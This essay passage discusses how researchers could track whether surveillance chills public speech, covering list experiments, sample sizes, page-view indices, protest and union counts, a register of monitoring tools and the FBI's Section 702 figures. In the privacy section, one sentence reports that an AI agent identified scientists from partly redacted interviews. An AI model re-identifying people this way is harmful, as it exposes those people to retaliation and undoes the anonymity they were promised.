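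In 2025 President Trump pushed out the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving one Republican on a board that needs three members to conduct business, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A district court ruled the firings unlawful, but an appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on a related one, according to the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank where Eddington works. In November 2026, James was still urging the court to protect the board in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026).

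The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's remaining staff published its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* in April 2026. The report covers only changes since 2023, and its key findings don't mention whether the public speaks or reads less.

The staff worried about something like a chill inside the FBI. The bureau's searches for Americans in Section 702 data fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. The Justice Department suggested that paperwork, constant audits and fear of discipline might be putting agents off lawful searches, although nobody had analysed the causes systematically. The searches that stopped could equally be ones that agents should never have run. Anyone tracking a chill among the public faces the same problem, because a falling count doesn't show what people would have done without the fear.

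### A survey that people can answer safely

A tracking programme would centre on a survey that asks the public the same questions, in the same words, every year. Some would be sensitive, such as whether protest is justified, and some neutral, such as whether people work too many hours. If refusals to answer rise only on the sensitive questions, people are probably becoming more careful, but if they rise on both kinds, people may just be tired of surveys.

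A random half of respondents would first read a reminder of surveillance, as in Karpa's experiment in Kazakhstan. Changes in the gap between the two halves are easy to misread on their own. Suppose that over five years, refusals without a reminder rise from 30% to 36%, while the reminder's effect shrinks from 3 points to 1. It is more likely that more people had surveillance in mind without being reminded than that surveillance had come to matter less.

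The survey also needs a way to answer without being identifiable, such as a list experiment, in which respondents report only how many statements they agree with. If one random group sees three harmless statements and another sees the same three plus a sensitive one, the estimate is

**share who agree with the sensitive statement = average count with four statements − average count with three**

If the averages are 1.8 and 1.4, about 40% agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell which 40%.

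In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick used this method online in China in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 people each time.

| Statement | Agreed when asked directly | Agreed in list experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| Government works for the people | 91% | about 65% |
| China's system of government is the best | 86% | just over 50% |
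| Would not protest, out of fear | 8%* | nearly 40% |

*\*Of the 64% who said they would not protest. The direct figures are from June.*

People seem to have overstated their support for the government by 28.5 points on average. Carter and colleagues cite a review of 21 studies that found an average overstatement of 14 points in authoritarian countries, and a Russian study that found an overstatement of only 7 points in support for Vladimir Putin.

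The result on protest matters most for a tracker because the direct question made fear look like support. Asked directly, 92% of those who would not protest said it was because they supported the government's policies, and 8% cited fear. The 8% amounts to about 5% of all respondents, compared with 40% in the list version. The true gap between the two methods is hard to determine because some of it comes from the wording. The direct question made people choose between fear and support. In the list version, a person who felt both could count the statement about fear, and so could a person who would never protest and skimmed over the reason. Offering the same choice in both formats would show how much of the gap comes from the wording.

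### Where list experiments go wrong

The method protects people only if their count doesn't reveal their answer to the sensitive statement. A respondent who agrees with all four statements reveals that she agrees with the sensitive one, so if it concerns her fear of the police, she may report three. If the sensitive statement is about supporting a leader, someone who agrees with none reveals that he doesn't support the leader, so he may report one. Carter and colleagues reduced both problems by choosing harmless statements so that few people would agree with all of them or none of them. For example, hardly anyone prefers both city life and village life.

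The harmless statements should also be impossible to check. An earlier Chinese survey found no concealment, but one of its statements was that the respondent attends a sports match once a week. An official who knew the respondent's habits could subtract that statement from the count. Interviewers in other face-to-face surveys have seen people count the statements on their fingers.

Even a good list may not remove all fear, because respondents can suspect the website itself. Carter and colleagues found lower stated support for statements that implicated the leadership less directly, so some respondents may still have protected themselves on the riskiest statement. The researchers therefore treat 50–70% as an upper limit on real support. The pattern doesn't prove that respondents were afraid, because they may simply like Xi better than the system.

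A list experiment keeps answers anonymous, but the harmless statements add noise, so it needs about 13 times as many people as a direct question for the same precision. Carter and colleagues focused on people who finished in 5 to 25 minutes, roughly 80% of each sample, or about 800 people per list. If the counts typically differ from their average by 0.9, each estimate has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. That is precise enough to detect a 28-point gap but not to track a 3-point change. A sensible tracker would use direct questions every year to follow the trend, and a large list experiment every few years to check how much people hide when asked directly.

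### How many people it takes

For direct questions, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

*p₁* and *p₂* are the shares before and after, written as fractions. The 7.85 assumes the conventional 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and 80% chance of detecting a real change of the chosen size. The 80% is the survey's power.

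| Change to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Refusals rise from 30% to 35% | 1,370 |
| Refusals rise from 30% to 33% | 3,760 |
| Refusals rise from 30% to 31% | 33,300 |
| Share who join a protest falls from 2% to 1.6% | 17,300 |

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the change, so detecting a change one third as large takes about nine times as many people. These figures assume simple random samples. Real polls weight their respondents to match the population, which usually makes the results less precise and so requires even more people.

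Most national polls interview about 1,000 people. If refusals rose from 30% to 33% in a year, a repeat poll of that size would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the rise. The estimated rise would have to reach about 4 points to be statistically significant, so the polls that did detect it would exaggerate it. Even with 1,700 people per group, as in Karpa's experiment, the chance of detecting a 3-point rise on a single question is slightly below half. With 1,000 people, the chance of detecting a 1-point rise is about 8%. Headlines that self-censorship has jumped or stalled since last year's poll therefore mean little unless the change is at least about 6 points.

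A long series of polls tracks gradual change better than a pair of polls. Ten annual polls of 1,000 people could detect a steady rise of about 0.45 points a year, or 4 points from first to last. Interviewing the same people twice also reduces the number of people needed. If their answers in the two years have a correlation of 0.6, about 1,500 people can replace two separate samples of 3,760. However, frightened people may leave the panel, which would make it look less fearful each year.

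A national sample of 3,760 adults includes too few of the people most at risk for researchers to learn much about them. If visa holders are 1% of adults, it contains about 38 of them. They need a separate survey, as do other small groups such as activists and journalists.

### Traffic to sensitive pages

People's reading leaves a record even when nobody interviews them. Researchers could follow views of sensitive encyclopedia articles and compare them with views of matched neutral ones:

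**index = (sensitive views ÷ neutral views now) ÷ (sensitive views ÷ neutral views in the baseline period)**

Suppose a set of sensitive articles had 60,000 monthly views in the baseline year and its matched set had 50,000, a ratio of 1.2. If the figures are now 57,000 and 52,000, the ratio is 1.10 and the index is 0.91. Views of the sensitive articles have fallen by 9% relative to the matched set.

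Penney's Wikipedia study left out phones and couldn't separate the effect of fear from that of fading news interest. Since July 2015, Wikipedia's operator has published view counts for each article that include phones and apps, which solves the first problem. Comparing articles that draw similar news interest would reduce the second. After a bombing, readers look up both the type of bomb and the place where it went off, but only looking up the bomb might seem suspicious. Comparing views of those two articles would cancel out much of the news effect, unlike comparing the bomb article with one on bridges.

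The researchers should publish the list of pairs before anything happens. Otherwise they could drop awkward articles after seeing the results, or critics could suspect them of it. They would also have to watch for people switching from an encyclopedia to a chatbot. If people move their sensitive questions first, because a chat feels more private, the index would fall even though they are asking as much as ever.

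### Protests, petitions, memberships and union filings

These counts come closest to measuring how a chill would harm the public, but other causes affect them just as strongly. In the United States, petitions for union elections doubled from 1,638 in the 2021 fiscal year to 3,286 in 2024, while employers were adopting more monitoring software. The total isn't enough to tell whether the software reduced the number of petitions or increased it by giving workers another complaint.

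The filings also miss the earliest stage of organizing. A union in the US needs signatures from at least 30% of the workers before it can petition for an election, so a campaign that stops at 10% because workers are afraid is never counted. Unions could record how many people they approached in each campaign and how many signed. Associations could count people who left separately from people who never joined.

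For protests, comparing places is more useful than following a national total. To detect a 10% difference in protests between monitored and unmonitored cities, researchers would need about 1,500 protests in the unmonitored group. If each city has 20 a year, that means one year of data from about 75 cities in each group. This assumes that protests occur independently, but one grievance often sets off many at once, so several times as many protests may be needed. A national total of a few hundred marches could hardly reveal an effect of this size.

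### A register of monitoring tools

Linking a change in any of these series to surveillance requires a record of when and where surveillance changed. In China, researchers used dated procurement contracts as a substitute. A proper register would list each tool, where it is used, the agency or employer using it, whether it can identify individuals, and what happens to the people it identifies.

Tracking a growing chill would require knowing when each tool came into use and when the public learned of it. Suppose a city switches on facial recognition in March and a newspaper reveals it in September. People can't be deterred by cameras they don't know about, so a fall in protests from March points to preemption, while a further fall from September points to deterrence. The two are much harder to separate if the city announces the system on the day it starts, so it helps to study places where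 the dates differ.

The FBI's figures show why the register must also record changes in the rules. The bureau's searches for Americans in Section 702 data fell from about 3.17 million in the first half of 2021 to 223,041 in the second half. The bureau had changed its software so that agents had to choose to include this data. In addition, nearly all of the first-half searches came from several batches that one user ran to find potential victims of a Russian cyber threat. An analyst with only the two totals might have concluded that monitoring had collapsed.

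Another FBI figure, closer to political expression, counts searches involving political, media and religious organisations, or prominent people in them. These searches rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI attributed the rise to operational need and to staff becoming more familiar with the rules, but had not formally examined the reasons.

The register should also record when monitoring ends, since a recovery afterwards is good evidence that monitoring caused the original fall. Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Existing court authorisations continue until they run out, and lawmakers have said that the court granted them for one year in March 2026, so this collection should end around March 2027 unless Congress passes a new law. Few people are likely to notice, which makes it a poor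 test of deterrence, but a survey that began before then could show whether those who do notice speak more freely.

### Existing series

The best-known American survey series began in 1954, when the sociologist Samuel Stouffer had interviewers ask people whether they felt as free to speak their minds as they used to. About 13% said they did not. The political scientists James Gibson and Joseph Sutherland found that the share had risen to 40% by 2019.

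That rise is too large to be sampling error, but Gibson and Sutherland link it mainly to political polarization and fear of other people's reactions. The question doesn't mention surveillance, so a survey tracking its effects would need a follow-up about whom people fear. The question also measures change within a person's own life. People who have been careful since childhood can truthfully say they feel as free as ever, so a country where everyone had always been afraid could score well.

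Expert indices cover far more countries. V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, has country experts rate freedom of discussion and government monitoring of social media. Freedom House, an American organisation, scores countries from 0 to 4 on whether people can express political views without fear of surveillance or retribution.

Such ratings can reveal a collapse like Hong Kong's, but a rise in refusals from 30% to 33% would hardly move a five-step scale. More seriously, experts may lower a country's score because they have read about new surveillance. The score would then partly measure the monitoring itself, and would correlate with a register of monitoring tools even if nobody had changed their behaviour. Indices are therefore more useful for choosing which countries to survey than for estimating the effect.

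### What could spoil the signal

A tracker that starts in 2027 would measure only changes from that year, so it would miss whatever people were already withholding. In a country where people have long been afraid to speak, it could show years of stability. Large list experiments help because they estimate how much people hide at the time of the survey. Researchers could also compare people who recently moved from a lightly monitored place to a heavily monitored one with people who moved the other way, though people who choose to move may differ from the start.

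Distrust of the survey is harder to deal with, because the people the survey is meant to find are the least likely to take part. Researchers should record how many people decline the invitation, leave at the first page or stop at a particular question, and report these figures with the results. They could also randomly vary who appears to run the survey, for example by naming a domestic university in half of the invitations and a foreign one in the other half (both would have to be real partners). If refusal rates differ between the two groups, some of the apparent caution about politics is distrust of whoever runs the survey.

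When political conversation moves to private channels, the drop in public posts looks like a chill even though people are talking as much as before. To detect this, the survey could include a question about how often people discussed politics in the past week in public posts, in closed groups and face to face. A shift away from public posts would still matter, because closed groups don't reach strangers.

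Preemption can make a country look content, because residents who never hear of a march can truthfully say that fear didn't keep them away. Surveys that measure willingness to take part can also ask whether anyone invited respondents to a protest, a petition or a union meeting in the past year. If invitations fall while willingness holds steady, the organizers may have gone. A fall in willingness alone suggests deterrence. Invitations could also fall because organizers invite only trusted friends, so the tracker needs counts of detentions, police visits and refused permits as well.

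### The privacy risk of tracking

A survey of who is afraid to criticise the government is useful to that government. Open-ended answers carry the greatest risk, since an AI agent has already identified some scientists from partly redacted interviews. Researchers should avoid free-text questions, store contact details separately from answers, delete those details soon, and publish only totals. Interviewing the same people each year requires keeping their contact details for longer, but researchers could limit the risk by replacing a third of the panel every year and deleting the details of those who leave.

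A list experiment is safer because it doesn't record any one person's sensitive answer, though the answer can be inferred for people who agree with every statement or with none. Page-view counts need a minimum size, because reporting that two people in a village read about the banned party could put them under suspicion, while the same figure for a country is harmless. The register carries the least risk to individuals, since it describes the tools that police forces and employers use. A protest database can be the most dangerous if it keeps photographs or links to posts, so it should store the place, date and number of people and discard the rest.

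These precautions don't help if the public doesn't trust them, and a tracker run by the government would invite suspicion even in a democracy. In the United States, the oversight board that might have commissioned one now has a single member. Universities in several countries could run the tracker with published code and no access for police, but a court might still order them to hand over any data they had collected and not yet deleted.
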